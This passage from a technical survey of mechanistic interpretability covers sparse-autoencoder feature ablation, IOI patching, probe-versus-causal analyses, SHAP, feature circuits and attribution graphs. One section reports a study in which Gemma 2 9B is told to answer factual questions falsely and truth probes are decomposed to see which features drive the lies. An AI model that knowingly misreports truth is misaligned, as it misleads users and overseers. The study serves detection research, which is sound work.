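When the error is added back, the reconstruction cancels out, so ablating a feature amounts to subtracting its coefficient times its direction from the activation. In the earlier example, TopK represented the activation (3, 1) with one feature of direction (1, 0) and coefficient 3, leaving an error of (0, 1). Ablating that feature with the error added back gives (0, 1). Without the error it gives (0, 0), and the measured effect would include the loss of the second entry, which the feature never represented.

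Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, add the reconstruction error back when they measure a model's accuracy on a task. To measure a single feature's effect, they leave the error out and compare a run on $\hat{x}$ with a run on $\hat{x} - z_j d_j$. Ablating with or without the error subtracts the same vector, so the error isn't counted as part of the feature's effect in either case. But without the error, the reconstruction has already changed the activations before the feature is removed, and later layers may respond differently to the subtraction.

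Zero is a more natural replacement value for a feature than for an attention head, because most features are already at zero on most tokens. Where a feature is inactive, setting it to zero changes nothing.

The subtracted vector always points along $d_j$, but its effect on the output can vary a lot. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts in Gemma 2 2B and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Among 10,632 features involved in recalling which country a city is in, only 25 pushed the logits in one consistent direction. Among 239 features selected on tasks such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule, 3 did. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps to copy any word has to raise the logit for "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. An average ablation effect may therefore not hold for prompts other than those used to measure it.

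### A five-stage study of GPT-2 small

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) combined patching, an SAE and feature ablation on the IOI task. The study has five stages: stating hypotheses in advance, extracting features, testing them causally, testing their robustness, and using them in a deployed system. Patching came before feature extraction because it showed where to train the SAE.

Munigety patched between prompts that had the same sentence structure but different names. Copying the clean output of head 9.9 at the final "to" into the corrupted run recovered 1.02 of the gap in logit difference. Head 9.6 recovered 0.32 and head 10.0 recovered 0.11, while patching head 10.7 widened the gap by 0.54 of its original size. The recoveries of separate heads need not add up to 1, so the 1.02 for head 9.9 doesn't mean that the other heads contribute nothing.

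This identifies only a few of the IOI circuit's 26 heads, though Munigety describes it as recovering the circuit. The repeated name is in the same position in both prompts, so this kind of patching can't reveal the position signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on.

Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues checked that role by reversing the sign of the two heads' OV matrices. The reversed matrices put the name among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Munigety mislabels head 10.7 as a backup head and treats its negative recovery as typical of one, but the measurement itself fits Wang and colleagues' account.

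Munigety then trained an SAE on the layer 9 residual stream at the final "to" of 2,000 IOI prompts, which were built from 16 names, seven places and seven objects. The SAE has 1,024 features, which is 1.33 times the 768 entries of the residual stream, not the four times stated in the paper. About 87 features are active per prompt, and they explain 99.8% of the variance. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the SAE only had to reconstruct one position in one type of sentence and had about one feature for every two training prompts.

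*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) compared SAEs trained on ordinary text with SAEs trained on IOI data, and found that their interpretable features for the IOI task were qualitatively similar.

Each of the 16 names had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer (mean activation 30 to 52) and weakly active when it was the repeated name (0 to 7). Removing one of these features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67, or about 18%, when its name was the answer, and barely changed it on other prompts. This is good evidence that the features affect the choice of name.

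Munigety next removed up to fifteen of the features at once and averaged the results over prompts with all the names. The last column below shows the expected drop if removing each feature caused a drop of 0.67 logits on prompts with its own name, which make up a sixteenth of the total, and no drop on the others.

| Features removed | Mean logit difference | Right answers | Actual drop | Expected drop |
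|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% | – | – |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3.54 | 98.4% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but that the model doesn't need them, even as a group. The experiment doesn't really test this, because the ten most selective features belong to ten different names. On a Mary prompt, the ablation removes Mary's feature and nine others that are nearly inactive. The close match between the actual and expected drops for ten features supports this reading. The 98% mainly shows that losing about one name feature rarely overturns a lead of 3.7 logits. A test of redundancy would remove every feature for "Mary" at once. Even then, head 10.0 and any later backup heads could copy the name again from its original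 position.

Joint ablation can harm performance far more when all the features are active on the same prompts. Hoang and colleagues selected features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. In one task, the model had to find trigger words in a list and answer with the label paired with them in earlier examples. Removing nine features of a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18%. Removing nine others with similar activity left accuracy at 94% on average.

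The fifteen name features explain 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the full SAE. Munigety takes this to mean that the interpreted features cover less than a third of what the activation encodes. But only about one of the fifteen is strongly active on any prompt, and the largest feature on each prompt explains 25% of the variance, so 31% is not especially low. The remaining variance may reflect the place, the object or the sentence structure, and the share of variance doesn't measure how much any of these matters for the answer.

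### When the prompt changes

Munigety repeated the tests on altered prompts. With new places and objects, the average effect of removing a feature fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.79 logits. With eight new names, none of the ten most selective features was the most active for any name. Instead, each name most strongly activated one of three other features, and Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate shared the same one. The apparent pattern of one feature per name therefore depends partly on which names were in the training prompts.

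The third change reworded the sentence, as in "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed a drink to". The model still solved the task, and head 9.9 still recovered 0.96 of the gap. The name features were nearly as active as before, with means of 27 to 44. But removing one now had an effect of only 0.42 logits, down from 0.89. The effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08 for the "Sid" feature, but only from 0.92 to 0.74 for the "Mary" feature. The model's overall lead shrank by only 14%, which explains little of these drops.

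The size of the decline is uncertain because Munigety reports two sets of figures for the original prompts without explaining the difference. The average effect is 0.67 in one place and 0.89 in another, and the effect for "Sid" is 0.34 and 0.85. Measured from 0.67, the decline is 37%. Either way, a feature can remain a good detector of a name while having less influence on the answer. This is unsurprising given Hoang and colleagues' finding that later layers can respond differently to the same change.

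For the last stage, Munigety used the features as monitors to detect which name the model was about to give. All ten separated the test prompts perfectly, but the negative examples did not contain the name, so a simple text search would have done as well. Munigety also estimated that a monitor could cut the cost of errors in a customer-service system from $1,000 to $8.96 per 1,000 queries. This assumes that 2% of queries contain an error, that a missed error costs $50 and that a false alarm costs $0.42. GPT-2 small made no mistakes on the ordinary prompts, so Munigety could not use them to test whether the monitor catches real errors.

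### Selectivity against causal effect

Selectivity is easy to measure without intervening, but Munigety found that more selective features tended to have smaller effects when ablated. For each of ten features, the selectivity ratio is its mean activation when its name is the answer divided by its mean activation when its name is the repeated one. The correlation between this ratio and the effect of ablation was −0.56.

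The correlation has a p-value of about 0.09, and with only ten features it would have to be beyond ±0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Correlating the ranks instead of the raw values gives only −0.41. The negative relationship also depends on three features with very high ratios, "Sid" (321), "Eve" (165) and "Adam" (80). Among the other seven, the rank correlation is positive, at 0.46.

Munigety states that these three features have the three smallest effects, but in the paper's table the smallest are those for "Eve" (0.30), "Sid" (0.34) and "Dan" (0.41), while "Adam" has 0.52. "Dan" has the lowest selectivity ratio of all ten.

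The ratio is also a poor measure of selectivity at the high end. If a feature's mean activation is 40 when its name is the answer, a ratio of 80 means an activation of 0.5 in the other role, and a ratio of 320 means 0.125. That difference is tiny compared with 40, but it quadruples the ratio. The data show that high selectivity doesn't guarantee a large effect, but they are too weak to show that it predicts a small one.

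### Which parts of a probe's reading drive the answer

Because an accurate probe may read information that the model doesn't use, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split one probe's reading into SAE features to find out which of them affect behaviour. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly. Their probe is a direction $w$ in layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Its score is approximately a sum over the features of an SAE:

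$$w \cdot x \approx \text{constant} + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the 16,384 features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by the average size of the derivative of the model's True-minus-False score with respect to the feature's coefficient. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

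They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False". The "shared" set contains features near the top of both rankings. For the "learned" set, they searched for the features that contributed most to the probe's score, taking the features' activations into account.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
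|---|---|---|
| Learned | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest derivative | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Ablating the learned set of 16 features had nearly the same effect as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1% of answers. The model kept answering "True" or "False", so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But the ablation did not make the model honest. In a test of the shared set on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

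The features closest to the probe moved its score three times as much as the shared features did but flipped half as many answers. The shared features had a smaller advantage on statements not used in the ranking, where they flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that ranked highly only for the probe.

The learned set also complicates the contrast between reading and behaviour, because it changed both the most. The two weaker rankings both ignore how active a feature is. Ablation removes $z_i d_i$, so its effect is roughly the derivative multiplied by $z_i$. Ablating a feature with a large derivative can therefore have little effect if $z_i$ is small. The poor result for derivatives alone is not evidence against attribution patching, which multiplies the derivative by the activation.

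### SHAP and gradient rankings

SHAP is a widely used attribution method based on the Shapley value from game theory. It credits each feature with its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares SHAP with gradient methods on film reviews, using GPT-2 small and a layer 7 SAE with 32,768 features.

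They first trained probes to predict a review's sentiment from the features, and used the attribution methods to explain the probes' predictions. They then intervened on the same features in GPT-2 small and measured how this changed its score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful". The baseline was the SAE's unedited reconstruction.

For a small neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method ranked 116 features fairly similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the ablation effects. On 20 randomly chosen features, the size of the attribution correlated with the size of the effect at 0.19, 0.11 and −0.07. None of these correlations was significant, but with 20 features a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A larger test on all 116 features, which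 added to each feature's coefficient instead of setting it to zero, found a significant correlation of 0.28 for SHAP.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared attributions calculated for one sentence with attributions averaged over 2,000 sentences. The single-sentence attributions seemed far better at predicting which ablations mattered, but much of that advantage came from identifying which features were active in the sentence. Among active features only, their correlation with the size of the ablation's effect was 0.08 for the neural-network probe, compared with 0.37 for the averaged attributions.

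The single-sentence version did better on the direction of the effect, at 0.09 against −0.44. But 0.09 is still very low, and the averages may be failing for a technical reason. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in the test sentences and in a set of background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely random. Something similar probably happens with the neural-network probe.

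Another test checked whether SHAP could identify the features that changed when a sentiment word was added or deleted. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, where guessing would score 0.5. The model's own score moved in the expected direction for only 70% of additions and 77% of deletions, so the test itself is also noisy.

The attributions in this study explain a probe, while the ablations change the language model. Even a perfect explanation of the probe might not match the ablation results if the probe and the model use different features, as Tiwari and colleagues found for truth. The low correlations show that this way of finding important features is unreliable, but not whether the problem comes from SHAP or the probe.

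### Removing several features together

In the most direct test of whether the effects of single features add up, Ma and colleagues removed different subsets of a prompt's 16 most active features and kept everything else fixed, including the reconstruction error. They fitted a model that adds up one fixed effect for each feature. At their main test layers, in the second half of three language models, this sum left 1.5 to 8.2% of the variation unexplained across six tasks, and 1.5 to 4.2% for IOI.

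Effects usually add up less well in earlier layers. In GPT-2 small, the unexplained share on a copying task was 30% at layer 4 and 1.3% at layer 10. In Mistral 7B, the share for IOI fell from 12.7% at layer 8 to 1.5% at layer 24. One reason is that features in later layers have fewer remaining layers in which to interact. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception on the copying task, where the share rose from 20% to 26%.

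Ma and colleagues estimated each feature's effect from many subsets, in which about half of the other features were missing too, so their figures don't show that one can ablate features one at a time and add up the results. In the earlier example of two heads that each write 4 and back each other up, ablating each head separately would predict no loss from removing both. But a sum fitted to all four combinations of keeping or removing the heads gives each an effect of 2 and explains two-thirds of the variation. Adding a term for the pair explains the rest. In the real models, pair terms improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 settings tested.

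Removing more features can also have a smaller effect than removing fewer, even if the features don't interact. When Tiwari and colleagues removed more and more shared features, the proportion of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126. The model's average True-minus-False score fell from 2.28 to 0.10 and then recovered to 1.87. The last 30 features pushed the answer in the opposite direction from the first 96, so removing them cancelled much of the earlier change.

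Features at different layers may combine less predictably. Ma and colleagues also strengthened 16 features in Llama 3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions. Adding up the features' separate effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39%. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise, since accuracy on 1,400 questions changes in small steps.

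## Building circuits out of sparse features

Researchers join the features of many layers into one graph to find out which features produce which others, because measuring each feature's effect separately doesn't show this. Each feature is a node, and each edge is weighted by an estimate of how strongly one feature affects a later one. A circuit is a small part of the graph that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a task.

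### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such graphs for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, with separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer. An activation is exactly the sum of its SAE features and the reconstruction error, so the team could treat both as parts of the model. An error node stands for everything the SAE misses at one layer and token, and it can affect the output even though nobody can label it.

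The method needs pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". It then has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the value of every feature and error.
2. Estimate each node's effect on the score with attribution patching, average over many pairs, and drop the nodes with small effects.
3. Estimate the edges between the remaining nodes in a similar way, and drop the weak ones.
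4. Mean-ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the score survives.

A single derivative gave good estimates for most nodes but underestimated the effects of the first MLP and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the derivative over ten points between the two stored values. For the last step, they calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

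where $m(M)$ is the intact model's average score, $m(C)$ is the score with only the circuit left, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every node ablated. If these are 3, 2.5 and 1, the faithfulness is 0.75.

On subject-verb agreement, about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the score, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes to account for half. The comparison is biased towards features because an error node counts as one node but holds a whole vector, and removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the model. The "neurons" were also coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which Arora and colleagues later found makes neuron circuits look far larger than they need to be. The test left out the first third of each circuit because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

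A circuit that a person can read is much smaller and less faithful. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", which should continue with "have", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. In both models, some features detect whether the main noun is singular or plural and promote the matching verb form. Others detect the end of the clause "that the teacher sees" and help carry the noun's number to that point. Gemma also has features that track the noun's number at every token until the noun phrase ends. This is a plausible account of agreement, but both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21, which means they reproduce only about a fifth of the effect.

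### Removing irrelevant features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to correct a biased classifier. They trained classifiers on top of both models to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone, and nobody could discover this from the labels.

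The researchers call their method SHIFT. They computed a circuit for each classifier and inspected every feature in it, 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to a person's profession, such as those that promote words associated with women. They set these features to zero and then, as an optional step, retrained the final classification layer on the same biased data.

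The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% means the output doesn't depend on gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
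|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

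After retraining, the corrected classifiers nearly matched ones trained on balanced data, which the method never used. In Gemma, removing the features also damaged the classification of professions, and retraining repaired this without bringing the bias back. The result is good evidence that people can use feature labels to decide what to remove, but it provides little evidence about the edges, because the correction needed only a list of features. Gender is also easy to spot in a label, and a subtler bias might be harder to recognise.

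### When the next layer selects different features

In one test, the edges did badly at explaining individual predictions of GPT-2 small. A researcher posting as David on the forum LessWrong applied the method of Marks and colleagues to five prompts and looked at the feature with the largest estimated effect on each prediction. Only two of the five features fitted the model's top answer. One promoted closing parentheses after "Copyright (C", and the other promoted "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". A third promoted capitalised transition words after "Make America Great", which the model completes with "Again". A fourth promoted surnames that go with "Michael", a near match for the model's answer, "Jordan".

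Even in the two successful cases, the strongest edges led back to features with no clear meaning or to a feature for casual exclamations. David concluded that ordinary SAEs can't be chained together into full explanations. Five prompts are too few to establish that, and looking at one feature per prompt is a harsh test. But later measurements did show a specific problem with such chains.

An edge from a feature in one SAE to a feature in the next predicts how changing the first feature will change the second one's score. The usual graph treats the next SAE's selection of features as fixed, but a small change in scores can change which features it selects. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two largest of three scores, 5, 3 and 2.9, and zeroing an earlier feature lowers the second score to 2.8. The usual graph predicts coefficients of 5, 2.8 and 0. But the third score is now larger than the second,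 so the actual coefficients are 5, 0 and 2.9.

Li defines a feature's margin as the distance between its score and the point where its selection would change. Zeroing one feature changed the next layer's selection in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for about three-quarters or more of the squared change in coefficients.

Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every score and then selects again. In one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, this cut the median error in the predicted change in coefficients from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The gain disappeared when Li removed all 16 active features at once, with errors of 0.670 for the margin graph and 0.631 for the usual one. Running the model's layer again was also faster than using the margin graph at ordinary scales. For 48 interventions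 on a data-centre GPU, rerunning the layer took 2.9 milliseconds and the margin graph took 10.3.

The margin graph predicted the coefficients better than the usual graph did, but it predicted the model's output worse. Li put each graph's predicted coefficients back into the model and compared the resulting change in the logit difference on subject-verb agreement with the true change. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction jumps but the model's activation barely moves, so the reconstruction error must jump the other way. The test held that error fixed. Much of what the margin graph predicts correctly is a side effect of the SAE's selection rule.

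The same omission causes large errors in predictions across two layers. When Li passed a predicted change through the features of a middle SAE, the final coefficients had an error of 0.884 with the usual graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Following the change directly through the residual stream gave an error of 0.053. These results are for TopK SAEs. With a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose coefficients grow smoothly from zero, the usual graph's error for one layer was only 0.075. The Pythia circuits of Marks and colleagues use ReLU SAEs, so they should be less affected.

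### Attribution graphs

MLPs cause another difficulty because they are nonlinear. One feature's effect on a later one depends on what else is active, and a derivative describes that effect only for small changes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by replacing the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder takes the same input from the residual stream as the MLP and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features.

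They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature coefficients, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. Without the cross-layer design, a graph often contains long chains of near-identical features that pass the same information from layer to layer. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1.

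When the transcoder replaced every MLP in an 18-layer test model, the model still chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with over 80% confidence, so the test was harder than ordinary text. Half is still too low for studying individual answers, so for each prompt they add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values in the original run. The output of this "local replacement model" matches the original exactly, but only because of these corrections, so the match doesn't show that the two models work in the same way.

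With these parts frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's coefficient and $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the linear routes between them, including those through attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its score before the threshold. In a made-up case, a "say Austin" feature gets 2.0 from "Texas", 1.2 from "say a capital" and −0.2 from an error node, for a score of 3.0. If its threshold is 2.5, it is active, but it would be inactive without either of the two features.

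Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say Austin", that path has a strength of 0.3. With the rescaled edges in a matrix $A$, the total over paths of every length is

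$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

and the method keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and test the result by intervening on the original model.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out the state and then its capital, or use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found both routes in the attribution graph. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together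 activate "say Austin" features. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside these steps.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced how a model completes a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It tested the resulting graph by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that were not capitals.

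Lindsey and colleagues tested the middle step more directly by swapping features. They took the "California" features from a version of the prompt about Oakland. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention.

The changed answers are better evidence than the changed features, because the interventions hold the network at altered values up to a chosen layer, and any feature before that layer must respond as the graph predicts. Multiplying a feature's activation by a negative number is a stronger intervention than ablation and may push the model outside its normal range. It shows that the features can control the answer, but not how much they contribute at their ordinary strength.

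Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those examples, the mechanism they describe is only a small part of what the model does.

### What frozen attention hides

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what a head copies but not why it attended to that token. For the induction prompt about Aunt Sally, the original graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally". It didn't show the role of "Aunt" before the name, and that role is what makes this induction.

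Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where 1945 was option B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph did not show why the model chose option B over the others.

To fill this gap, Kamath and colleagues first had to find out which heads were responsible for an edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge can cross many layers and pass through several heads on the way. If each layer offers twelve heads and the option of skipping them all, there are 13⁵, or 371,293, possible sequences over just five layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore went back to SAEs on the residual stream of every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge between two tokens can then pass through only one head at a time, and each head's share, its head loading, is

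$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

The vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions of the two features, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their coefficients, and the last factor is the head's attention weight between their positions. A head therefore has a high loading only if it attends to the source and its OV circuit turns the source feature into something like the target feature. With this approach, however, influences through MLPs are no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for the prompt being studied.

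QK attribution then breaks down the attention score of each head with a high loading into pairs of features. On the Aunt Sally prompt, the experiment that removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys at "Sally" confirmed that the heads at the second "Aunt" depend on them. QK attribution also explained the earlier step, in which some heads at "Sally" act as previous token heads. They attend to the previous word because "first name" features in the query match features in the key for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

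One head can use several matches at once. For example, when the prompt contains the longer name "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", the model answers "Sue". "Mary" features in the query match features for the token after "Mary", and features for an aunt's name separately match each other.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads that attend to a "correct answer" feature tend to do so somewhat in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys at option B and added them at option A or option C. The model's answer changed as they varied the strength of these interventions. The heads therefore depend on earlier layers having already marked the correct option with these features.

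### Errors and missing steps

Error nodes are a large part of many attribution graphs. The biggest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In an example from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to tokens in the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. With ordinary transcoders that had the same total number of features, only 37% traced back to the prompt. When a prompt used scrambled spelling to request malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

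The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for a well-known name suppress "can't answer" features, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan wouldn't show the suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing that question with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

Feature labels are another source of error. On twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active every time, so a label such as "say during" is too broad for any one feature.

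The edges, which estimate the influence of one feature on another, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the local replacement model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with those in the original model. The discrepancies grew over more layers, especially in the size of the changes. Collapsing repeated features can also hide real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this.

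An outside test on a known circuit gave mixed results. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 59% token accuracy on GPT-2 small. They studied the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the correct completion is a number above 11. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that, depending on the starting year, raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

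Some of the transcoder's features did promote larger numbers, but less neatly. One of the most influential features strongly promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, and another affected the output only when that year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active before the second half of phrases such as "pros and cons". Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, while the earlier study had combined many, which may explain some of the difference. Even when a graph's features are relevant and readable, it can evidently describe the mechanism less clearly than a study of neurons.

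### Circuits without a trained dictionary

Arora and colleagues build their graphs from MLP neurons, which need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Their attribution method, RelP, treats the nonlinear parts of the model as multipliers fixed at their values on the prompt. It then scores all the neurons in one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients they tested needs ten. RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features on subject-verb agreement. Reducing the number of edges was harder. A graph that started from 1,000 neurons needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. That is a fifth or more of the possible edges, which the paper puts at up to 500,000.

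They also repeated the Dallas study in Llama 3.1 8B. The method picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but changing the "state" group did not. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The accounts were therefore similar across two models and two kinds of node, although the researchers chose the 23 neurons with the earlier result in mind.

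Arora and colleagues report that RelP is also the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a shared set of tests for interpretability methods. This result supports their way of ranking nodes, but it doesn't show whether neurons or SAE features make better nodes.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, go further and also avoid gradients and patching. Their method, UNPACK, builds a graph from one ordinary run of the model. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the answer's score, called credit, and passes this credit backwards. It divides a head's credit among the positions the head read from, according to what each supplied. It then splits each share equally between the earlier components that shaped the head's query, key and value there, though this equal split is a convention and isn't measured in the model.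 The process continues until it reaches the input tokens. Unlike the original attribution graphs, UNPACK can therefore trace why a head attended to a position.

On the IOI task, UNPACK recovered several known connections in GPT-2 small. It found the S-inhibition heads every time when tracing back from the name movers' queries, with a median rank of first among earlier heads, but only 48% of the time when tracing back from the keys, with a median rank of tenth. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries. In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the estimated strength of a component's connections had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the damage from cutting them.

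These rankings left out the heads in the model's first layer, which get high credit on every prompt. To test whether that credit was related to the task, Chen and colleagues used control prompts in which no name repeats. The known circuit components in the third to seventh layers then appeared among the traced inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, but those in the first layer appeared about as often as before. The first layer seems to contribute a constant background that has little to do with choosing the right name. A single run can't separate this background from credit related to the task, so UNPACK still needs a suitable comparison prompt, which some tasks don't have. Its nodes are also whole heads and MLPs, so the graph shows which components passed information on but not what the information was.

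## Negation and line breaking, traced from input to output

A list of important components is rarely enough to explain a model's answer. Two recent studies each combined several methods to trace one behaviour from the prompt to the output. One covers how Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B process the word "not", and the other covers how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines.

### Wrong answers from models that register "not"

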